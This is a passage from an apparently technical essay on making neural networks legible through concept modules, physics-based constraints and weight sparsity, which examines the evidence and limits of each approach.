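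Two problems unrelated to concepts explain some of the shortfall. During the main training run, the researchers gradually raised the proportion of masked tokens, which left the model with too little context to learn from. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through the run and then fell by roughly a quarter. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. The final training stage corrected both problems and raised the model's scores from about 30% to 46% on MMLU and from 14% to 44% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

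The gap of about 10% that Madsen and colleagues report applies to the base model. After they trained the model to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while five similar models averaged 45.4%, a relative gap of 26%. Again, nobody can tell how much of the gap the concepts caused, but a developer deciding whether to use the finished model would care more about this comparison.

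The study makes it unlikely that a concept module of this kind carries a steep penalty that grows with scale. But it doesn't give a figure for the penalty at eight billion weights, and the data don't fully support the claim that the penalty is fixed.

### Four measures of legibility

Madsen and colleagues also report that models become easier to understand as they grow, based on four measures that all improved with compute in the small concept models. The bias from the fixed library may also affect this result, since a model too small to use 33,732 concepts will probably do badly on measures of how well it uses them.

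The first measure is the concept loss, which is 0.002 for Steerling-8B. A low loss is weak evidence of accurate detection because it is an average over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If ten labels apply to a typical passage, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every label the same small probability would score about 0.003. Guide Labs reported a more informative figure in its release announcement, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts. This means that the model ranks a passage with a concept above one without it 96.2% of the time.

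The second measure is how well the words that each concept's vector favours most match the concept's name. Mistral rates the match from 1 to 5, and Steerling-8B averages 3.77, between a partial match and a mostly good one. This is more impressive for the main training run, when nothing directly rewarded the match, than for the final stage. The steering phases in that stage rewarded the model for producing a concept's typical words whenever the researchers injected its vector, which is close to training on the test. Even so, the score barely rose, from 3.73 to 3.77.

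The third is the independence loss, which detects only linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Suppose the activation for "sports" is equally often one unit below its average, at its average, or one unit above, and the activation for an unnamed concept is the square of its distance from that average (1, 0 or 1). The two activations have zero correlation, yet the first completely determines the second. The loss would not penalize this, although the model would still represent some information about sports if someone switched off the named concept.

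Madsen and colleagues defend the linear version by arguing that the output layer adds up the parts linearly, so a clean split of the score requires linear independence. But the test is too weak for an overseer who wants to remove a concept, because the overseer needs to know that no other variable carries it. Even the linear overlap got worse after the model was trained to follow instructions, with the loss rising from 1.55 to 2.86.

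### The share that has names

The fourth measure, *concept contribution*, comes closest to the coverage condition. It is the share of a token's score that comes from the concept module and not from the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling-8B's concept contribution averages 87.6%, and 89.3% after instruction training. This measure counts unnamed concepts in full, so it is not the share of the output that people can understand. In the "embryo" example, named concepts contribute 2.0, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.1. Concept contribution is therefore 3.5 / 3.6, or 97%, but named concepts account for only 2.0 / 3.6, or 56%.

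The published figures pool the two kinds of concept, so the share of Steerling-8B's output that comes from named concepts remains unknown. With a pooled average of 87.6%, named concepts could account for most of a typical score or hardly any of it. Madsen and colleagues already compute both parts to get the pooled figure, so they could report them separately without training anything new.

Ignoring the signs can also overstate how much the concepts contribute. If the named concepts add 3.0 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 3.0 and the residual adds 0.5, concept contribution is 6.0 / 6.5, or 92%, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score of 0.5 equals the residual.

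The unnamed concepts can still be readable. Guide Labs labels them after training by looking at the words each one favours (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). One responds to British spellings, another to "you" in six languages, and another to broken text encoding. Most unnamed concepts score around 0.20 to 0.30 on a combined measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. However, a language model rated both groups as similarly crisp and useful.

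Naming a variable by inspecting it after training is post-hoc interpretability, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The method has an advantage here because these variables contribute to the output by construction, and their immediate effect on a score is known exactly. But their meaning is not known exactly, and no training loss makes them match the names they are later given.

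## Constraining a model with physical laws

In physics, unlike in general text, people settled on useful quantities and the equations connecting them long before neural networks existed. A developer can therefore require a network to obey an equation instead of collecting labels for concepts. They can penalize the network for breaking the equation, or choose an architecture that derives motion from an energy function or has a symmetry built in.

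### One pendulum, three constraints

Two numbers describe the state of a frictionless pendulum, its angle q and its momentum p. With convenient units, it moves according to

dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −6 sin q

and its energy, E = p²/2 + 6(1 − cos q), never changes.

An unconstrained network takes q and p and learns their two rates of change from examples. To predict the motion, a computer repeatedly updates q and p by a small step at those rates. Suppose the network has learned the second rate almost perfectly, as −6 sin q + 0.01p. The extra term changes the energy at a rate of 0.01p², which is never negative. The energy of a small swing therefore doubles about every 27 swings, as if someone kept pushing the pendulum.

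A *physics-informed neural network*, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, takes a time t and outputs the angle q(t) directly. Its loss has one term for the measured angles and another for violations of the law:

L = mean of (q(tᵢ) − qᵢ)² + λ · mean of (q″(tⱼ) + 6 sin q(tⱼ))²

Here q″ is the acceleration, which a computer can calculate from the network. The second bracket is zero wherever the law holds. The times tⱼ are checkpoints that need no measurements, so a developer can add as many as the computer can handle. Raissi and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which a sharp front forms. Using 100 known values at the start and edges and 10,000 checkpoints, a network with 3,021 weights found the solution to within 0.07%.

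Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, put the law into the architecture. Their network outputs a single number, H(q, p), and a computer derives the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Training compares these rates with the observed ones:

L = ‖∂H/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂H/∂q + dp/dt‖

Whatever function H the network learns, the motion keeps its value constant, because

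dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

No choice of H can produce the unconstrained network's error, but the Hamiltonian network can still be wrong in other ways. If it learns 6.06 where the true value is 6, small swings are about 0.5% too fast, but they don't gain energy. In Greydanus and colleagues' pendulum experiments, both networks fitted individual data points about equally well, but the unconstrained one drifted from the true motion. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the test with momentum estimated from positions and finds the same drift.

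The third constraint uses the fact that a pendulum's motion to the left mirrors its motion to the right. A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here g is the transformation. For molecules it is usually a rotation, so that turning a molecule turns the predicted forces with it. For the pendulum, any network N can supply a mirror-symmetric one:

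f(q, p) = ½ [N(q, p) − N(−q, −p)]

If N wrongly adds a constant push to the right, the push cancels out. The error of 0.01p remains because it is mirror-symmetric. A perfectly equivariant network can therefore still predict that a system gains energy from nothing.

### Lawful motion, unreadable variables

These networks received the angle and momentum, or the time, as labelled inputs. A network that has to find its own variables can conserve energy even if those variables have no obvious meaning to a person. For example, if q is the position and p the momentum, the pair Q = p and P = −q satisfies Hamilton's equations exactly as well as the original pair, so someone who took Q for the position would be reading the momentum.

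Greydanus and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a network to compress images of a pendulum into two hidden numbers. They added a loss that made the second number track the change in the first from one frame to the next, as momentum does for position. The loss didn't make the reconstructed images worse, and the predictions stayed accurate for hundreds of frames. But the loss doesn't fully settle what the numbers mean. In small swings, momentum changes at a rate nearly proportional to the angle, so a network that swapped the two numbers' roles could also satisfy the loss quite well.

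*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) gives a stricter definition for *world models*, which are networks that predict how their surroundings will change. It requires a translation v from the hidden state z to the physical state, such that

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Predicting one step with the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then applying the true physics. A probe that reads off the angle at one moment doesn't establish this, because the translated variables must also change correctly over time. However, the definition doesn't limit how complicated the translation v may be, and a translation that nobody can follow is little help to an overseer.

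Some recent world models learn readable quantities without being constrained by physical laws. Probes recover an agent's location almost perfectly from the hidden state of *LeWorldModel* (2026), which learns from pixels. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to predict further ahead made position and velocity easier to read than training it to predict a single step.

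By contrast, linear probes recovered drag poorly from the hidden state, although the model's forecasts of gliding objects depended on it systematically. An overseer who trusted the probes would wrongly conclude that the model ignored drag.

It is also unclear whether such models have anything like a general law. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) compared how video models represent an object's direction of motion with how they represent whether an event is physically possible. The two representations were nearly at right angles, which is evidence against the models reusing one set of motion variables for different physical tasks.

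### A model trained on orbits

Planets are a good test of whether accurate prediction leads a network to the underlying law. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict planets' positions. The model had 109 million weights and learned from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect agreement.

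They then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already worked with masses and distances should learn this quickly and apply one rule everywhere, but this model's force predictions were poor. The researchers ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predictions for five samples of solar systems and got a different formula for each. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

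Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules instead of one law. They tested how a model adapts to a new task, so their results are weaker evidence about what the model computes when it predicts orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the original model's internals in *From Kepler to Newton*. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly and therefore couldn't compute reliable distances. The researchers instead gave new models plain coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Predictions improved, but Newton's force didn't emerge clearly until the researchers also limited how many past positions the model could use.

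| Past positions available | Fit of probes for force (R²) | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Two positions are enough to estimate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all the information required to apply Newton's law. With 100 positions, the model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and averaging over many points makes it less sensitive to noise. Restricting the model to two positions therefore produced the deeper law but made predictions worse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, which might justify the loss of accuracy.

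Both models are legible to someone who knows what to look for. Someone who probed the second one only for forces would get mediocre results and miss the axes of the ellipse. The evidence has the usual weakness of probes. The orbits were also idealised, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

### Penalties that hold only at the checkpoints

Physics-informed networks gave erratic results from the start. In the Burgers test, with the same 100 known values, the error was 6.6% when the equation was checked at 2,000 points, 27% at 4,000 and 0.07% at 10,000.

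Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found failures on much easier equations. One describes a pattern u that slides sideways at a constant speed β:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The solution is the starting pattern shifted by βt, where β is the speed. Yet for speeds above 10, the network's error reached almost 100%. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%. The networks were large enough to represent the right answers, but the penalty made the loss hard to minimise. Raising the speed gradually during training, or solving one short stretch of time after another, made errors up to 10 to 100 times smaller.

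More recently, *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) argued that the optimisation succeeds at the checkpoints but the network overfits to them. The paper measured the violation between the checkpoints as well as at them. The failed network matched the starting pattern, then fell to zero over most of the remaining time, where it obeyed the law because a pattern that is zero everywhere also satisfies the sliding equation. In the transition from the starting pattern to zero, it broke the law and kept the violation small only at the checkpoints.

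A regulariser that penalises steep changes in the violation from place to place fixed this. At a speed of 50, the average error fell to about 0.0005% with 800 points. The best earlier network in the comparison had an error of 0.6% with 10,403 points. Developers can also test for the failure by evaluating the law at thousands of new points, which requires no new measurements. A large gap between the violations at those points and the ones at the training points reveals the failure.

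None of this shows that such a network is worth using, because engineers already have numerical methods for solving equations. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that reported machine learning beating these methods on fluid problems, and found that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. They also found that researchers tend not to publish negative results. Andersen and Matsubara's new results don't answer this criticism, because their main comparison is with other neural networks.

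### Forces without an energy

Chemists use neural networks to simulate how atoms move. The traditional design resembles the Hamiltonian approach in that the network computes the potential energy V of an arrangement of atoms, and the force on each atom is the downward slope of that energy, F = −∇V. Computing the slope makes the model two to three times as slow as one that outputs forces directly. Several recent models therefore output forces without computing the energy first, and their developers hope the network will learn from the data to conserve total energy.

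Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested this on liquid water. The direct model's force errors were about 30% larger. Isolated water should stay at about the same temperature, but in a simulation with the direct model it heated by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second. With ORB, a widely used general-purpose model, the water heated ten times as fast.

If forces come from an energy, moving atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as much as moving B changes the force on A, in matching directions. The researchers measured how much their direct model violated this rule on a scale from 0 to 1, and it scored only 0.004. Even this small violation ruins a simulation, because the simulation repeats its calculation so many times.

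Simulations can include a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to control the temperature, but it may only hide the fault. With one type of thermostat, the average temperature in a simulation using ORB was within about a degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. A thermostat that acts strongly on each atom separately avoided this, but it slowed the atoms' diffusion about fivefold. The simulation then has to run for longer, which cancels the gain in computing speed.

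Combining direct forces with forces derived from an energy works better. Bigi and colleagues trained one network to produce both, then used the direct forces at every step and corrected them with the energy-derived forces at every eighth. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops the same idea, using a separate model that needs less computation for the direct forces.

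Newer models still show the difference. *MatCalc* (2026) compares direct and conservative models trained on the same large collection of materials. They predict structures and formation energies equally well, but the direct models' errors on stiffness are two to three times as large. On thermal conductivity, the direct version of ORB has six times the error of the conservative version (on a logarithmic scale). Someone who tested only structures and formation energies would see no reason to require energy conservation. It may indeed be unnecessary for someone who only needs to find a stable arrangement of atoms. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that direct forces can be sufficient for some of these searches, although the search is not guaranteed to converge.

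### Symmetry at scale

A network can also learn a symmetry from examples, especially if the developer adds randomly rotated copies of the training data, so building the symmetry into the architecture might help only when data is scarce. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on simulations of rigid objects that fall and collide, comparing an ordinary transformer with one whose architecture respects rotations, reflections and shifts in position.

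Rotated copies did close the gap in data efficiency, provided that the ordinary model could train on them for long enough. But with unlimited data and equal compute, the equivariant model's loss was still about half as large. The fitted curves for the lowest loss at compute C were

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

By the first formula, an ordinary model would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The ratio between the curves shrinks from about 2.3 to 1.8 over the tested range, and they would cross near 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest compute budget in the study. The exponents are uncertain enough that they may be equal, so this predicted crossing is unreliable. These figures are also theoretical operation counts. Models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, and the equivariant software used the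 hardware less efficiently, so most of the equivariant model's advantage could disappear in practice.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a result more favourable to built-in structure. They trained models on 34 million molecular configurations and found that the advantage of equivariance grew with compute, measured in either operations or hours of training. Adding a penalty for asymmetric predictions to an ordinary network didn't give the same benefit. However, their models were small enough to fit on one graphics processor, and the architectures differed in more than their symmetry.

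The developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, removed a built-in constraint on how the model handles rotation. AlphaFold 2 represented each amino acid as a small rigid frame with a position and an orientation, and its final stage treated a rotated protein as the same protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, has no such stage. It starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step, having learned about rotation from randomly turned examples. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers had found no benefit from equivariance.

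The developers also wanted AlphaFold 3 to predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and drug molecules, and frames designed for amino acids are awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules. They had already found that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy when they removed most of the complexity from its final stage. Dropping the frames fits the bitter lesson, but as a result AlphaFold 3 sometimes places atoms on top of one another or produces the mirror image of the right molecule.

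The two versions differ little in legibility. Atom positions are as easy to read as frames, and in both versions a large opaque network does most of the computation before the final stage. The case is therefore evidence about the drawbacks of a particular geometric design, not those of making a model's reasoning readable.

### When to impose a law

A law helps most when it is exactly true, the architecture can guarantee it, and small violations build up over many steps. Energy conservation in a long molecular simulation meets all three conditions. Ignoring it makes the simulation at most three times faster, and the hybrid method achieves most of that speedup anyway.

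A built-in physical law is a hindrance when it is false for the system being modelled. Greydanus and colleagues trained their network on measurements of a real pendulum, which gradually lost energy to friction. The network roughly conserved the energy because it had no way to represent the loss. A developer can fix this by modelling friction separately, but has to know that it is there. Size is another obstacle. According to *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025), networks of this kind have typically dealt with systems that have few variables. If the equations are complete and a good numerical solver exists, a network may be unnecessary.

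Developers who decide against building a law into a model can still use it to test the model. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) checked 64 pretrained models of atomic forces against 14 properties that the true energy must have, such as staying the same after a rotation. The right answers are known exactly, so the tests need no labelled data. Models with similar published accuracy differed by up to a factor of 100 in how well they satisfied these properties. Further training improved one model's accuracy on reference data while its energy surface deteriorated, until simulations using the model failed.

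An engineer can check whether a model's predictions conserve energy without understanding its hidden variables. For oversight, this is a more dependable benefit than readable internals. But most of what people want to know about a language model, such as whether it is misleading a user, can't be tested against a conservation law.

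## Penalising complexity so that the network is easier to read

A developer with no physical law to impose and no list of concepts can still limit a network's complexity. The limit can be a penalty in the training loss, a change to the architecture or a cap on the number of connections. With these methods, people look for recognisable parts only after training, whereas Steerling-8B learned its named concepts from labels.

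### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Each layer of a network contains *neurons*, and each neuron computes one number. Reading a network would be easier if every neuron stood for one thing, but some respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars.

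The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature uses a combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the results and treats anything negative as zero. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which count as zero. The readings are wrong when features coincide. If A and B are both present, for example, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of them, so the network can represent an extra feature with only rare errors.

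The first neuron responds to all three features. Counting its positive and negative activity separately, as Cammarata does, would distinguish A from B and C, but not B from C.

If superposition is the right explanation, polysemantic neurons are useful to the network, and getting rid of them should reduce its capability.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce superposition by changing the function that a language model applies to its neurons. Their *softmax linear unit* multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction that depends on all the neurons in the layer:

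SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose value is much larger than the rest. Four neurons with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) therefore keep roughly those values, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron is almost unchanged, but a feature spread over several neurons shrinks.

The neurons seemed much easier to understand, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's values to a standard size. Any remaining performance gap was equivalent to at most a 5% difference in size, even at 50 billion weights.

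To measure legibility, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model they came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated it, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. The researchers also made progress on the first layer, where they had previously understood almost nothing, finding, for example, separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

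The normalisation step, however, may have let superposition back in. Multiplying all its inputs by the same number α makes no difference to its output:

LN(αx) = LN(x)

When a feature is spread over many neurons, the softmax linear unit shrinks the whole vector and normalisation then enlarges it, so the feature can still affect the output. But it appears only as small values that a reader would probably ignore.

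Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they matched that description. After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the difference was large. They concluded that their design probably made some features easier to read while hiding others. They still thought it was an improvement, but warned that it could mislead people into thinking they had seen every feature.

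They later lost confidence in the measure of legibility too, because it covered only strong activations. The softmax linear unit favours large, clean activations, so a test of only those will overstate how legible the network is.

### Connections that do nothing useful

Even if every neuron had one meaning, a reader would still have to understand the weights between neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, shows why ordinary training makes this difficult. In a transformer, layers pass information through a shared vector called the *residual stream*. The small model in the note had only 256 numbers in this vector to represent thousands of tokens and features, so strengthening one connection also changed others.

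The researchers rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections nearly always outweigh it, so it does little harm. But someone reading the connections in order of strength would see this one first and might look for a purpose it doesn't have.

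Most such connections are dispensable. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by 0.01, which means the probability the model typically gave the right token fell by about 1%. But about 99 million connections remained, over 30 times the number of weights in the model.

### Forcing weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI remove most of a model's connections during training, rather than sorting through them afterwards. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others, so training favours keeping each concept in one place.

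The researchers kept only the largest weights after each training step. They kept the same share of weights in every matrix, starting at 100% and usually falling to the target over the first half of training. In a small test, this hard limit gave a slightly lower loss at every level of sparsity than a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. The researchers also set three quarters of the activations to zero at various points in the network.

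The only component that stays dense is a table of how likely each token is to follow the previous one. Its values add directly to the model's output scores. People can easily understand such a table, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

Even in these models, no one can read everything at once. The researchers therefore wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. This search is called *pruning*. It treats the model as a set of nodes, such as neurons and the channels that carry information between layers, and learns which to keep by minimising

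task loss + κ × number of nodes kept

where κ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Pruning doesn't set a deleted node to zero but freezes it at its average value over the training text. The search has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark is the clearest result. It relies on an *attention head*, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another. Every earlier token has a key, k, and a value, v, and the current token has a query, q. The head adds up the values, giving the token at position j the weight

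aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

Suppose the model is given a piece of Python that opens with a double quotation mark. The two neurons mentioned earlier are both in the first layer. A later attention head takes its key from the neuron that detects any opening mark and its value from the other, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token with the largest key.

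Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text has ten tokens, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. The weight on the mark is then exp(5) / (exp(5) + 9), or about 0.94. If the mark is double, its value is +1 and the other values are 0, so the head outputs +0.94, which raises the score of a double closing mark. If the mark is single, its value is −1 and the output is −0.94.

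The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The others presumably matter for other text. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

Other circuits were less simple. To track whether a variable holds a set or a string, the model copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable, then uses the name to find that place again. The components that do this have 100 connections. The simplified circuit for nested lists has 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers think it would be hard to trace either circuit without a specific task to guide the search.

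The account of nested lists nevertheless led to another useful prediction besides the one about long lists. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so an unmatched bracket earlier in the text should cause an error. When the researchers put unmatched brackets in a comment before an ordinary list, the model closed the list as if it were nested. This result is better evidence for the account than a small diagram, because the researchers had not used such inputs to find the circuit.

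### Legibility against loss

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and ordinary models of equal training loss, mentioned earlier, held across the range of task losses the researchers tried.

Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and also lowered the loss. A wider model has more places to put those weights, so it can represent more with them and each neuron has fewer connections. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, describes this as an ongoing challenge.

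The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. On one common type of processor, the specialised units for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware could not close it, because routing individual weights takes up space on the chip. They conclude that their method won't produce frontier models.

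The researchers hope instead to build a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and then look for its mechanisms in larger models. They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. At each layer, a *bridge* translates between the two models' activations, and training requires the output to stay good when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

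In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges might let developers study one important behaviour, such as deception, without making the whole model sparse, but the evidence so far is limited to these two small cases.

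### When pruning invents a circuit

A circuit can do the task without being the one the full model uses. Gao and colleagues checked this by deleting each circuit from the full model, which severely damaged the model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that stricter tests exist, such as replacing the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, instead of with its average. Their circuits did much worse on this test.

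A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program then repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and found more serious problems, although the basic result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

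The researcher next replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that typically gave the "right" answer a probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but a search that finds only what the model has learned shouldn't have found a circuit for this task at all.

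Pruning can make a circuit appear to contain a mechanism that the full model never had, because deleting nodes creates a new model. Suppose three nodes add 2, 1 and −3 to the score of a word. In the full model they cancel out, but if pruning keeps only the first two, the word gains 3 points. With thousands of nodes, there are many such combinations for a search to find.

Pruning could also change the meaning of nodes in the real tasks. One node responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned one. An attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning.

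The most worrying test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The researcher pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun in these sentences by remembering Leo's gender, or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it doesn't rely on the second method. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of those produced a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender sentences. An overseer who trusted such a circuit would predict errors that the full model doesn't make.

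Normalisation was part of the problem here too. Deleting nodes makes the activations smaller, and the model's final normalisation then magnifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can seem to do what normally takes many. When the researcher held the scaling at the full model's level, the circuits became much larger. The change made the larger model's circuits generalise better, but made the smaller model's circuits generalise worse.

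Unlike the original, the replication set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful, though circuits for the pronoun task would then have had about 100 nodes. The researcher also stressed that the results are evidence against the pruning method and don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile.

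That seems right, but it leaves the 16-fold figure in doubt, because pruning produced the circuits on both sides of that comparison. The comparison would have to be repeated with a method that penalises unfaithful circuits. The failures that Gao and colleagues predicted for lists are better supported, because they occurred in the full model.

### Testing one weight at a time

Studying single weights avoids these problems, because it doesn't require choosing a task or pruning anything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automated method that sets one weight to zero, finds the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write short rules for what those places have in common. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

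To test a rule f, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They then do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has high recovery when the weight is kept only where the rule applies, and low recovery when it is kept only elsewhere. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If the loss is 2.341 in the first case and 2.348 in the second, the recoveries are 0.9 and 0.2. The rule passes, because the first must be at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. A rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere.

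The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed each test on text the language model had not seen when it wrote the rules. To pass the stricter test, a weight had to score reliably well across ten samples of such text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
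| Ordinary model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary public model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The workshop version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for ordinary ones. The stricter figures show a wider relative gap between sparse and ordinary models, since most of the apparent successes in ordinary models depended on the sample of text. The comparison between the two models from the replication is the most informative, because they have the same architecture.

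Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation, though some may need only a richer kind of rule. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens. The rules can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the true share of understandable weights may be higher.

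A rule that passes the test also does not fully explain a weight, because it predicts where the weight matters but not what it does there. The method can still reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Could readable representations make a model more capable?

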